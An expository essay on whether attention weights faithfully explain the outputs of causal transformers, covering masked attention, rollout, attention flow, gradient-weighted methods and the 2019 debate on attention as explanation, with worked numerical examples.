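# Attention-based explanations in causal transformers, and why they can ignore what the model has learned

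## How a causal transformer uses attention, and what an explanation of its output must do

An attention-based explanation uses a language model's attention weights to explain its output. These weights are numbers that set how much each part of a text contributes to each other part inside the model. The explanation is usually a heat-map of the input text, in which dark shading marks the words the model supposedly relied on. Researchers use these maps to study models, and developers show them to users who want to know where an answer came from.

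Attention weights are part of the transformer, a neural network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Transformers now underlie systems such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini. Models that only generate text generally use the decoder-only version, or causal transformer, in which information passes only from earlier words to later ones. This restriction alone determines part of what the attention weights look like, whatever the model has learned, which causes problems when attention is used to explain such models.

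### From a phrase to vectors

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is a teaching tool that runs OpenAI's small model GPT-2 in a web browser. GPT-2 is old, but it was chosen partly because its architecture resembles that of much more advanced models. In the tool's example, the phrase "Data visualization empowers" becomes four tokens: "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". GPT-2 then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming fifth.

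The model first looks up a learned vector for each token, which is a list of numbers (512 in the original transformer). GPT-2 adds another vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. The four resulting vectors, one per position, then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

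### One masked attention head

The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel and have their own weights. A head multiplies the vector at every position by each of three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for that position. To update position *i*, it takes the dot product of the query at *i* with the key at each position *j*. Each dot product is a score, which is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions.

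The head next divides each score by the square root of the number of entries in the key. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would make the gradients in the next step too small to learn from. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then the dot product of two vectors with 64 entries has variance 64 and a standard deviation of 8. Dividing by 8 brings the standard deviation back to 1.

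Then comes the causal mask, the rule that a position may attend only to itself and earlier positions. The head replaces the score of every later position with minus infinity. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, which turns them into shares between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Since the exponential of minus infinity is 0, later positions receive exactly nothing. The shares are the attention weights. With them the head forms a weighted sum of the values, and a last learned matrix, the output projection, maps this sum back to the size of the original vectors. In one line:

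$$\text{head}(i)=\Big(\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_jW_V\Big)W_O,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\big)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\big(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}\big)}$$

Here *i* is the position being updated, *j* is a position that supplies information, and *m* runs over all the positions visible from *i*. The vector *x<sub>j</sub>* is position *j*'s vector at the start of the layer. *W<sub>Q</sub>*, *W<sub>K</sub>*, *W<sub>V</sub>* and *W<sub>O</sub>* are the head's learned matrices for queries, keys, values and output. The query is *q<sub>i</sub>* = *x<sub>i</sub>W<sub>Q</sub>* and the key is *k<sub>j</sub>* = *x<sub>j</sub>W<sub>K</sub>*, and each has *d<sub>k</sub>* entries. The attention weight that position *i* gives to position *j* is *a<sub>ij</sub>*. The mask enters the formula only through the condition *j* ≤ *i*.

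For the four tokens above, one head's weights form a matrix like the following. The numbers are invented, but they obey the formula.

| Position under update | Data | visualization | em | powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| visualization | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| em | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0 |
| powers | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Each row shows how one position divides its attention, and its weights always sum to 1. The row for "em" comes from scores of 1.0, 2.0 and 0.5, whose exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 1.65. Dividing each exponential by their total gives weights of 0.23, 0.63 and 0.14. Each column shows how much attention one position receives from every position, including itself, and its sum can vary. The column for "Data" has four cells that can be nonzero, while the column for "powers" has only one. The matrix is lower-triangular, meaning that every entry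 above the diagonal is zero. Its top row is 1, 0, 0, 0 in every head that follows the formula, both before and after training, because the first position can attend only to itself.

Causal transformers need the mask because they are trained to predict each token of a text from those before it. If a position could use the next token, the model could copy the answer. An encoder such as BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which is trained to fill in hidden words, has no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other on both sides. Apart from this masking, the smaller of the two BERT models has nearly the same architecture as OpenAI's first GPT.

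### From many heads to the next token

Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads in each layer. The smaller BERT model has twelve layers of twelve heads, so it produces 144 attention matrices for one sentence. An explanation that shows one heat-map has to reduce all of these to a single picture.

The original description joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that this equals giving each head its own output matrix and adding up the results. The layer then adds that sum to the vector that was there before. The path that carries the old vector past the layer unchanged is the residual connection. The feed-forward part works the same way: it computes something from the vector at one position, with no access to the others, and adds its result. Leaving aside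 a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the whole layer is

$$x_i' = x_i+\sum_h \text{head}_h(i),\qquad x_i''=x_i'+\text{FFN}(x_i')$$

where *h* runs over the heads, FFN is the feed-forward network, and *x<sub>i</sub>''* goes on to the next layer.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, here that of "powers", by a matrix with one column per vocabulary token. This gives each token a raw score, or logit, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A setting called temperature can sharpen or flatten these probabilities. In one example from Cho and colleagues, "visualize" is the most likely next token at two temperatures, with a probability of 73.27 per cent at the lower one and 22.26 per cent at the higher one. The attention weights are the same in both cases, so it matters which quantity an explanation is meant to explain. Many methods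 explain the logit or the probability of one chosen token.

Because the components' outputs are added together, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can write the logits as a sum of one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward block, and one for the final token's starting vector. The last term does not involve attention, but it can matter. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which is so often followed by "Obama" that a direct route from the current token to the next can account for much of the prediction. A heat map of attention weights omits this contribution and those of the feed-forward blocks.

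Attention weights also become harder to interpret in deeper layers. In the first layer, the vector at position 2 represents only "visualization". By the second layer, it also holds whatever the first layer moved there from "Data". A large weight on position 2 in a late layer therefore applies to a mixture of the two, and the column label "visualization" becomes less accurate as depth increases.

### Attribution, faithfulness and plausibility

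The heat-map is one way to display an attribution, a list of scores meant to measure how much each input token contributed to an output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes it as a vector (*a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a<sub>n</sub>*) for an input of *n* tokens. There are many ways to compute the scores, such as deleting a token and observing the output, taking the gradient of the output with respect to the token's vector, or fitting a simpler model to approximate the one under study. Attention weights are another option, and they require little extra computation because the model already computes them. The crudest method takes the last row of one attention matrix, or the average of the last rows over all heads. More elaborate methods, such as attention rollout, multiply the matrices of successive layers.

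In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish attribution from explanation and interpretability. Explanation is the broader category and includes, for example, pointing to similar cases. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can predict or audit the whole model's behaviour from its structure. An attribution divides the credit for a single prediction. They also stress that every attribution method makes assumptions, and cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median correlation between different methods' rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5. When methods disagree that much, a reader needs some standard for judging an attribution other than how it looks.

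That standard is faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually computed. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) similarly defines plausibility as persuasiveness, regardless of whether the model was right or the interpretation faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning.

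An explanation can help people without being faithful to the model. Sun treats helpfulness as a separate quality, utility, and Jacovi and Goldberg give a counterexample to using it as a test of faithfulness. In their example, a system highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking maps and distrust the others, and their decisions would improve, even though no map would contain anything true about how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking whether a map was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the map.

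Jacovi and Goldberg would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input than require it to be perfect. An explanation simplifies, so it must lose something, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it misleads. Their approach seems right, though it leaves open how low a method can score and still be worth using.

### Where a head reads, what changed the output, what convinces

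In the bottom row of the matrix, "powers" gives 0.51 of its attention to "em". This weight is not enough to conclude that "em" was the most important token for the prediction. That conclusion conflates three questions, and we can answer only one of them from the weight.

Attention weights show only where a head reads from. Elhage and colleagues stress that the query and key matrices determine this source, while the value and output matrices separately determine what the head moves. Ferrando and colleagues add that attention weights alone don't account for the size of the vectors they multiply. A weight of 0.51 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.051, while a weight of 0.11 on a value vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.55, more than ten times as long.

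Finding out which tokens caused a change in the output requires an intervention. The simplest is ablation, which means removing or neutralising a token or a component and measuring the effect. If the probability of the predicted token was 0.30 with "visualization" in place and 0.05 without it, "visualization" scores 0.25. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a heat-map as a testable claim that erasing the supposedly important tokens should change the decision and erasing the unimportant ones should not. Ablation measures the effect on the output, which attention weights do not, but its results can still be hard to interpret. Deleting "em" leaves "powers" directly after "visualization", a string that hardly occurs in ordinary text, and the model's response to it may reveal little about the original phrase. If two tokens carry the same information, removing either may change nothing although the model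 used both.

Whether a person finds an attention map convincing depends on what that person already knows. Most readers would probably accept a map that highlights "Data" and "visualization" and doubt one that highlights "em", because they know English and something about data visualization, and the first two are meaningful words. Vaswani and colleagues reported that many attention heads in their model seemed to follow the syntax and meaning of the sentence, and suggested that attention might make models more interpretable as a side benefit. Their observation concerns where heads read, but it came to seem like an answer to the other two questions as well, partly because the pictures were so easy to understand.

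### The minimum demand on an explanation

An explanation of a trained model should at least depend on what that model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a study of heat-maps for image classifiers, note that a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, encode what it has learned. For a model that computes *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, the gradient gives the explanation (*w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>), which changes whenever the parameters do. But an edge detector can draw a persuasive outline of a bird without using any model. The study's parameter randomisation test therefore replaces trained parameters with random ones and checks whether the explanation changes. Even *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which revises how researchers should run such tests, accepts that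 a method independent of the model is no use for explaining or debugging it. An explanation that changes with the parameters may still be unfaithful, since it could be wrong both before and after the change. But if a trained causal transformer and a random one yield much the same map, the map can at most describe the architecture they share, including the mask.

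## How attention weights are turned into an explanation

Even unprocessed attention weights look like an explanation. Each visible token gets a non-negative weight, and the weights sum to 1, so they are easy to read as percentages of relevance. The model also computes them during the forward pass, the ordinary run that produces the output, whereas gradients need a backward pass as well, and deleting tokens one at a time needs an extra run for each token. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) still lists easy access and low computational demands as the attractions of attention-based methods. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes these methods as offering a more direct view of a model's reasoning than other techniques, though it warns against treating the weights as faithful explanations.

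The properties that make attention weights attractive as explanations have little to do with relevance. Softmax would produce weights that sum to one even from the scores of a model with random parameters. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, call it a coincidence that attention supplies one weight per input token. They also don't accept low computation as a reason to use attention, since a gradient takes one line of code and a single backward pass.

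### Choosing a row, a layer and a way to combine heads

Even the simplest attention map involves several choices. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Gemma-7B, a decoder-only model from Google with 28 layers of 16 heads. The model produces 448 attention matrices for one prompt. If the prompt has 1,000 tokens, each matrix has a million cells, nearly half of them zeros because of the causal mask.

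The simplest method, which researchers usually call raw attention, averages the heads of the last layer and takes one row of the result as the token scores. For a prompt of *n* tokens and *H* heads, the score of token *j* is the mean over heads of *a<sub>nj</sub>* in the last layer. This is the last row, which is the useful one in a causal transformer because the first position can attend only to itself. BERT-style classifiers base their decision on a special classification token at the start of the text, so code written for them often uses the first row.

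Averaging attention weights over heads can hide a specialised head. If one head of eight gives a token 0.90 and the other seven give it 0.02 each, the mean is 0.13 and the maximum is 0.90. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes the maximum in every layer, mixes in a small constant so that one low value cannot eliminate a token's score, and multiplies the results across layers. A token scores highly if some head in nearly every layer attends to it strongly from the predicting position. But a head that attends strongly to a token may still have no effect on the output, and neither the mean nor the maximum shows whether it does.

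Some methods use every row of the attention matrices. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) averages the matrices over all heads and layers, then sums each column to get the total attention each token receives from all positions. Dividing by the number of positions gives a mean. Both the total and the mean include attention from positions that may contribute little to the prediction.

A small example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a model with two layers and one head per layer reads "The cat sat" and produces the following attention matrices (the numbers are invented).

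$$A^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.2&0.8&0\\0.1&0.7&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&0.5&0\\0.3&0.3&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

Three attention maps from a single run of a two-layer model on "The cat sat" each rank a different token first. The last row of the last layer is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), which ranks "sat" first. Averaging the last rows of both layers gives (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), which ranks "cat" first. Averaging over all querying positions and both layers gives about (0.52, 0.38, 0.10), which ranks "The" first.

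### Attention rollout

None of these maps accounts for the mixing between layers. By layer 2 of the example, position 2 stands for 0.2 of "The" and 0.8 of "cat", judging by the layer 1 weights. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input tokens. They treat each weight as the proportion of information that passes between two positions. The weight of a path through the layers is the product of the weights along it, and a token's score is the sum over all paths that lead to it. Matrix multiplication does exactly this calculation. Without residual connections, the last row for the example is

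$$0.3\,(1,0,0)+0.3\,(0.2,0.8,0)+0.4\,(0.1,0.7,0.2)=(0.40,\ 0.52,\ 0.08).$$

The full method also allows for the residual connection. Abnar and Zuidema average the heads of each layer, add the identity matrix *I*, which stands for a position passing everything to itself, and rescale the rows so that they sum to 1 again:

$$\hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12\bar A^{(l)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)}$$

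Here *Ā*<sup>(*l*)</sup> is the average attention matrix of layer *l*, *L* is the number of layers, and the last row of *R* is the attribution. In the example, the rows of the adjusted first layer are (1, 0, 0), (0.1, 0.9, 0) and (0.05, 0.35, 0.6), and the last row of the adjusted second layer is (0.15, 0.15, 0.7). The result is

$$0.15\,(1,0,0)+0.15\,(0.1,0.9,0)+0.7\,(0.05,0.35,0.6)=(0.20,\ 0.38,\ 0.42).$$

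The top token has changed from "cat" to "sat", although the attention weights are the same. The half share is a convention that gives the attention matrix and the identity matrix equal weight. In a real model, the balance depends on the length of the vector from the attention heads relative to the vector it is added to, and this can differ by layer and position. In the example, the two tokens tie when the residual share is about 0.47, so a small error in that share could change the explanation.

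The order of multiplication matters too. *DEX-AR* (2026), a study of models that generate text about images, follows Abnar and Zuidema in putting the last layer on the left, then adds up the rows for all the tokens in the generated answer. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) puts the first layer on the left in its formula. If rows stand for querying positions and layers are numbered upwards from the input, that order gives (0.51, 0.41, 0.08) for the example without residual connections, and "The" ranks first.

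### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, treats each attention weight as a capacity, the most that can flow through that connection. For each input token, an algorithm finds the largest total flow between that token and the predicting position that stays within these capacities. A path can carry only as much as the smallest weight along it, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along each path.

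With half the weight assigned to the residual connection, "cat" can receive 0.15 through position 2 and 0.35 through position 3, for a total of 0.50. The same calculation gives 0.30 for "The" and 0.60 for "sat". The ranking matches rollout's, but the scores add up to 1.4, so they are no longer shares of a whole. The method is also slow. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that the computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text multiplies it by sixteen.

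Attention flow seemed for a time to have a firmer theoretical basis than rollout, because of a proof that turned out to contain an error. In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) tried to prove that its scores are Shapley values, at least within a layer. A Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players by giving each the average amount it adds over all the orders in which the players could join. The proof relies on tokens in the same layer not affecting each other's flow, but Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Attention Flows for General Transformers* that they can. For example, if two tokens can each send 0.5 to a position that can pass on only 0.5, whichever token joins second adds nothing. Metzger and colleagues instead compute a separate maximum flow for each token and define the joint payoff as the sum, which makes the scores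 Shapley values by definition. They rightly call this correspondence trivial. The payoff being divided is attention flow, so the result doesn't establish that a token affected the model's output.

Another problem with computing one flow for all tokens together is that the maximum flow can have more than one solution. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) found in *Generalized Attention Flow* that this happens often in practice. In the example without residual connections, the last position can send out a total of 1, split across the three tokens as either (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) or (0.3, 0.7, 0). Both solutions are optimal, but they give different top tokens. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty term that leaves only one solution.

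Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer encoder that they trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with a placeholder and ranked the tokens by how much this changed the probability of the correct answer. They then compared each method's ranking with this one and with a ranking from gradients. The table gives the average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences.

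| Method | With replacement, layer 1 | With replacement, layer 6 | With gradients, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

At the last layer, rollout and flow both clearly beat raw attention. But raw attention in the first layer, where each position still stands for one token, does almost as well as rollout over all six layers. The results vary a lot between sentences, with standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.39. On a second model, trained to classify sentiment, the correlations with gradients at the last layer were only 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

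These experiments used models without a causal mask, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would favour early tokens in a decoder. Lan and colleagues later tested rollout on Llama 3.1-8B, a decoder-only model, with 350 questions whose answers appeared in an accompanying passage. On a scale where 1 means ranking the answer's tokens above all others, rollout scored 0.147, compared with 0.113 for random scores and 0.601 for their own method. This scale measures how well a method locates the answer, which is different from how faithful it is to the model, but rollout was also closer to random scores than to the best method in their deletion test.

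### Weighting attention by its gradient

Rollout and flow also give the same map for every output the model could produce from a given input. If the model considers both "down" and "on" after "The cat sat", the attention weights are the same for both candidates, so the maps are too. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) makes this objection to rollout, and adds that rollout can't distinguish evidence for an output from evidence against it. If a head attends strongly to a token and moves a vector that makes "down" less likely, rollout still adds the weight to the token's score.

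Gradients can supply both pieces of information. Let *y* be the logit of the output to be explained. The gradient of *y* with respect to an attention weight estimates how much *y* would change if that weight rose slightly. With the formula for an attention head from the previous section, it is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_{ij}}=g_i\cdot\big(x_jW_VW_O\big),$$

where *g<sub>i</sub>* is the gradient of *y* with respect to the vector at position *i* just after the attention step. The expression in brackets is what the head would move from position *j* if it gave it all its attention. Multiplying the gradient by *a<sub>ij</sub>* therefore estimates how much the vector actually moved from *j* to *i* raised or lowered the logit. This takes account of the values and the output projection, which attention weights alone omit.

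Suppose the gradients of "down" with respect to the attention weights in the last row of layer 2 are 2, −1 and 0.5. Multiplying them by the weights (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) gives (0.6, −0.3, 0.2). "The" and "cat" have equal attention weights, but "The" supports the output and "cat" opposes it. For "on", the gradients could be −1, 2 and 0.5, and the two tokens would swap roles. Randl and colleagues apply this last-layer version to Gemma and Llama 3, averaging the products over heads without discarding the negative ones.

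To cover all the layers, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combine gradient weighting with rollout. Their method, often abbreviated to GAE, starts with *R* = *I* and updates it at each layer, from the first to the last:

$$\bar A^{(l)}=\frac1H\sum_h\big(\nabla A^{(l,h)}\odot A^{(l,h)}\big)^{+},\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A^{(l)}R$$

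∇*A* is the gradient of *y* with respect to the attention weights, ⊙ means multiplying matching cells, and the plus sign means replacing negative values with zero. Unlike in plain rollout, *Ā* here includes the gradients. Because the method removes negative values before averaging across heads, a token that contributes +0.6 through one head and −0.6 through another scores 0.3, although the two effects cancel out. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) adapts the approach to models that generate text by computing the gradients for selected output tokens and combining only the last few layers.

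The table shows what each construction takes into account.

| Construction | Mixing in earlier layers | Values and output projection | Feed-forward layers | Sign of the effect | Chosen output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last row of the last layer | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mean over querying positions | No | No | No | No | No |
| Rollout and flow | Yes, from attention weights | No | No | No | No |
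| Last-layer attention times gradient | No | Yes | Only through the gradient | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient-weighted rollout (GAE) | In principle | Yes | Only through the gradient | Positive part only | Yes |

Combining attention with gradients still gives the feed-forward layers no score of their own. The gradient reflects how later feed-forward layers respond to a small change in attention, but not what they contribute to the logit without such a change. Other methods use the lengths of the value vectors directly or learn the weighting from data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that combining gradients with attention generally works better than using attention alone.

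Gradient-weighted methods can also fail because of how the software returns attention weights. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) applied one such method to 100 images and got 100 blank maps. The software had returned copies of the attention weights computed alongside the forward pass. The model's output did not depend on those copies, so there were no gradients for any of the 24 layers. The blank maps made this failure easy to notice, but plain rollout, which doesn't use gradients, would have produced normal-looking maps from the same copies.

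### Why gradient-weighted rollout works, and where it fails

Researchers have used GAE on ultrasound scans, genetic data and speech, among other things. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, argue that it does not work in the way its formula suggests. For three layers, the updates multiply out to

$$R=I+\big(\bar A^{(1)}+\bar A^{(2)}+\bar A^{(3)}\big)+\big(\bar A^{(3)}\bar A^{(2)}+\bar A^{(3)}\bar A^{(1)}+\bar A^{(2)}\bar A^{(1)}\big)+\bar A^{(3)}\bar A^{(2)}\bar A^{(1)}.$$

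In plain rollout, multiplying the matrices makes sense because their entries are proportions. Once an entry includes a gradient, it is a contribution to the output and has the output's unit. Cui and Fan give the example of a model that predicts a length in metres. The entries of a single matrix are then in metres, those of a product of two matrices are in square metres, and those of a product of three are in cubic metres, so adding them has no clear meaning.

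Cui and Fan think the method works well because the matrix products are too small to matter. In an image classifier run on 5,000 images, the weighted attention values averaged about 0.00002, and only four of 2.3 billion reached 1. Multiplying such small values gives almost nothing, so most of the result comes from the sum of the single matrices. When Cui and Fan used only that sum to decide which parts of an image to remove, the results were nearly identical to those of the full method. They distrust removal tests as a measure of quality and used this one only to check that the sum and the full method gave similar results.

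If they are right, GAE mostly adds up what the final position took directly from each position in each layer, and hardly traces any paths. This brings back the problem rollout was meant to solve. A contribution from position 2 in a late layer counts towards "cat", regardless of what information that position holds by then.

The products can also outweigh the single-matrix terms. Cui and Fan built a small three-layer linear model in which the products were about 2 to 3 per cent of the single-matrix terms for the two ordinary tokens. After they multiplied the inputs by 10,000, the products were more than 10,000 times larger than those terms. The case is artificial, because they kept the attention weights fixed and left out layer normalisation, which would undo much of the rescaling in a real model. But under the formula, doubling the output *y* still doubles the single matrices and quadruples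 the products of two, so even the choice of output scale can change the ranking when scores are close.

Cui and Fan also tested two models that process images. In one, none of the 160 million weighted values were 1 or more, and in the other, 1,025 of 26.5 billion were. None of their three models is a decoder-only language model, so it remains open whether the products stay negligible in models of that kind.

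## The dispute over whether attention weights explain a prediction

The best-known dispute about whether attention explains predictions began in 2019 and mostly concerned small text classifiers with a single attention layer. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that attention weights generally don't show why such a model made its prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepted part of the first paper's evidence but argued that its conclusion went too far. Large decoder-only models differ from those classifiers in ways that strengthen some of the arguments and weaken others.

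Jain and Wallace assume that a faithful explanation should agree with other measures of how important each word was, and that a different explanation should go with a different output. If a model would have made the same prediction while attending to entirely different words, its attention to the original words can hardly be the reason for the prediction. The attention weights in their models often met neither condition.

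### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace mainly studied BiLSTMs, which are recurrent networks that process a text one word at a time and update a running summary. A BiLSTM makes one pass in each direction, so its vector for any word can hold information from the whole text. The attention layer gives each position one weight, and the prediction depends on the weighted sum of the vectors. The models' tasks included classifying film reviews and news articles, identifying diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions about short texts.

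For each input, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention weight and compared that ranking with two others. One used the gradient of the output with respect to each word, and the other used the change in the output when they left the word out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.37 means the rankings agree on about 69 of every 100 pairs, while unrelated rankings would agree on about 50.

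| Task and class | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leaving words out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, model without mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital notes, acute anaemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The last column comes from a simpler model that processes every word separately before the attention layer. Agreement is much better there. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM causes the trouble by mixing the words, as the early layers of a transformer do. The gradient shows how this works. Let *z* be the logit, *a<sub>t</sub>* the attention weight of position *t*, *x<sub>t</sub>* the word there, *h<sub>t</sub>* its vector just before the attention layer, and *θ* the weights of the output layer. With the attention weights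 held fixed, as in Jain and Wallace's calculation,

$$z=\sum_t a_t\,(\theta\cdot h_t),\qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t}=\sum_u a_u\;\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_u}{\partial x_t}.$$

In the simpler model, *h<sub>u</sub>* depends on *x<sub>t</sub>* only when *u* = *t*, so the gradient is *a<sub>t</sub>* times a factor for that word. Some of the agreement between attention weights and gradients therefore follows from the model's structure. In the BiLSTM, a word can affect the output through every position in the text, including positions with far larger weights than its own.

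One reply is that gradients and leave-one-out scores are imperfect standards, which Jain and Wallace admit. Attribution methods often disagree, so a low correlation doesn't show which ranking is wrong. Long texts also contain many irrelevant words, and Kendall's τ includes their largely arbitrary order. But that noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was on average more than 0.2 higher than that between attention and leave-one-out scores. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the evidence convincing and criticized other parts. Bastings and Filippova see some irony in judging attention against gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients as the standard could use them to explain the prediction instead.

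### Different weights, same output

In one of Jain and Wallace's examples, a BiLSTM gave a negative film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with high attention on the word "waste". They found another set of weights that concentrated on "was" and still produced 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

"Attention is not Explanation" applied two tests to all its datasets. The first shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times while keeping the vectors fixed. In the second, an optimiser searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output probabilities by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 in question answering. The paper measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that put all their weight on different words.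 The search often found weights close to that maximum, even for some texts in which the model had concentrated its attention on a few words. Notes that the model classified as showing diabetes were an exception. Moving attention in those notes did change the output, probably because a few words determine the classification.

The formula for *z* may help explain why the output can be so stable. The logit is a weighted average of one score per position, *θ* · *h<sub>t</sub>*. If mixing has spread the same evidence over the whole text and three positions score −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7, every set of weights gives a probability between 0.009 and 0.011. Measuring changes in probability can also hide large changes in the logit. Moving the logit from −4.6 to −9 lowers the probability from 0.01 to 0.0001, which counts as no change under a tolerance of 0.01, although the evidence against the review has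 almost doubled. Some of the alternative weights may therefore have changed what the model computed more than the probabilities suggest.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, gave attention an easier test. They asked whether it identifies the important vectors among those that enter the attention layer, not whether it identifies the important input words. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others so that they again summed to 1, and ran the rest of the model. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink to a size that never occurred in training, and the model's output might mean little. The models classified questions by topic or predicted a review's rating. In the main architecture, the last attention layer assigned weights to sentences, usually ten or fewer.

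The table gives the percentage of texts for which the model's decision changed after Serrano and Smith removed the sentence with the highest weight or another sentence at random.

| Dataset | Only removing the top sentence changes the decision | Only removing the random sentence does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo questions | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB reviews | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
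| Amazon reviews | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

Removing the sentence with the highest attention weight changed the decision more often than removing a random one. When only one of the two removals changed the decision, it was the removal of the top sentence in 74 to 90 per cent of cases. But in more than 80 per cent of texts neither removal changed the decision, perhaps because several sentences carried the same evidence. Even when the top weight exceeded the random sentence's weight by 0.4, the two removals often changed the output by almost the same amount.

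Serrano and Smith then removed vectors in ranked order, starting from the top, until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention weight usually needed fewer than a random order, but often many more than ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight. In ten of the 16 models that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for over half of the texts. Ranking by the product of the gradient and the attention weight often did slightly better still, which is consistent with the case for combining the two. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, and their results support this well. Their conclusion is more moderate than Jain and Wallace's.

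### Weights as part of a trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter had two objections to Jain and Wallace's experiments with alternative attention weights. First, Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for new weights separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so the search could vary 179 weights to match a single output number, and its success was unsurprising. The results did not show that any trained model would produce such weights. Second, Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one.

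The objections are stronger against the adversarial search than against the shuffling. Someone who shows a heat-map usually means that the model decided as it did because it attended to the dark words. If attending to random words would have led to the same decision, that claim is false for that text, even though the model would never have attended at random on its own.

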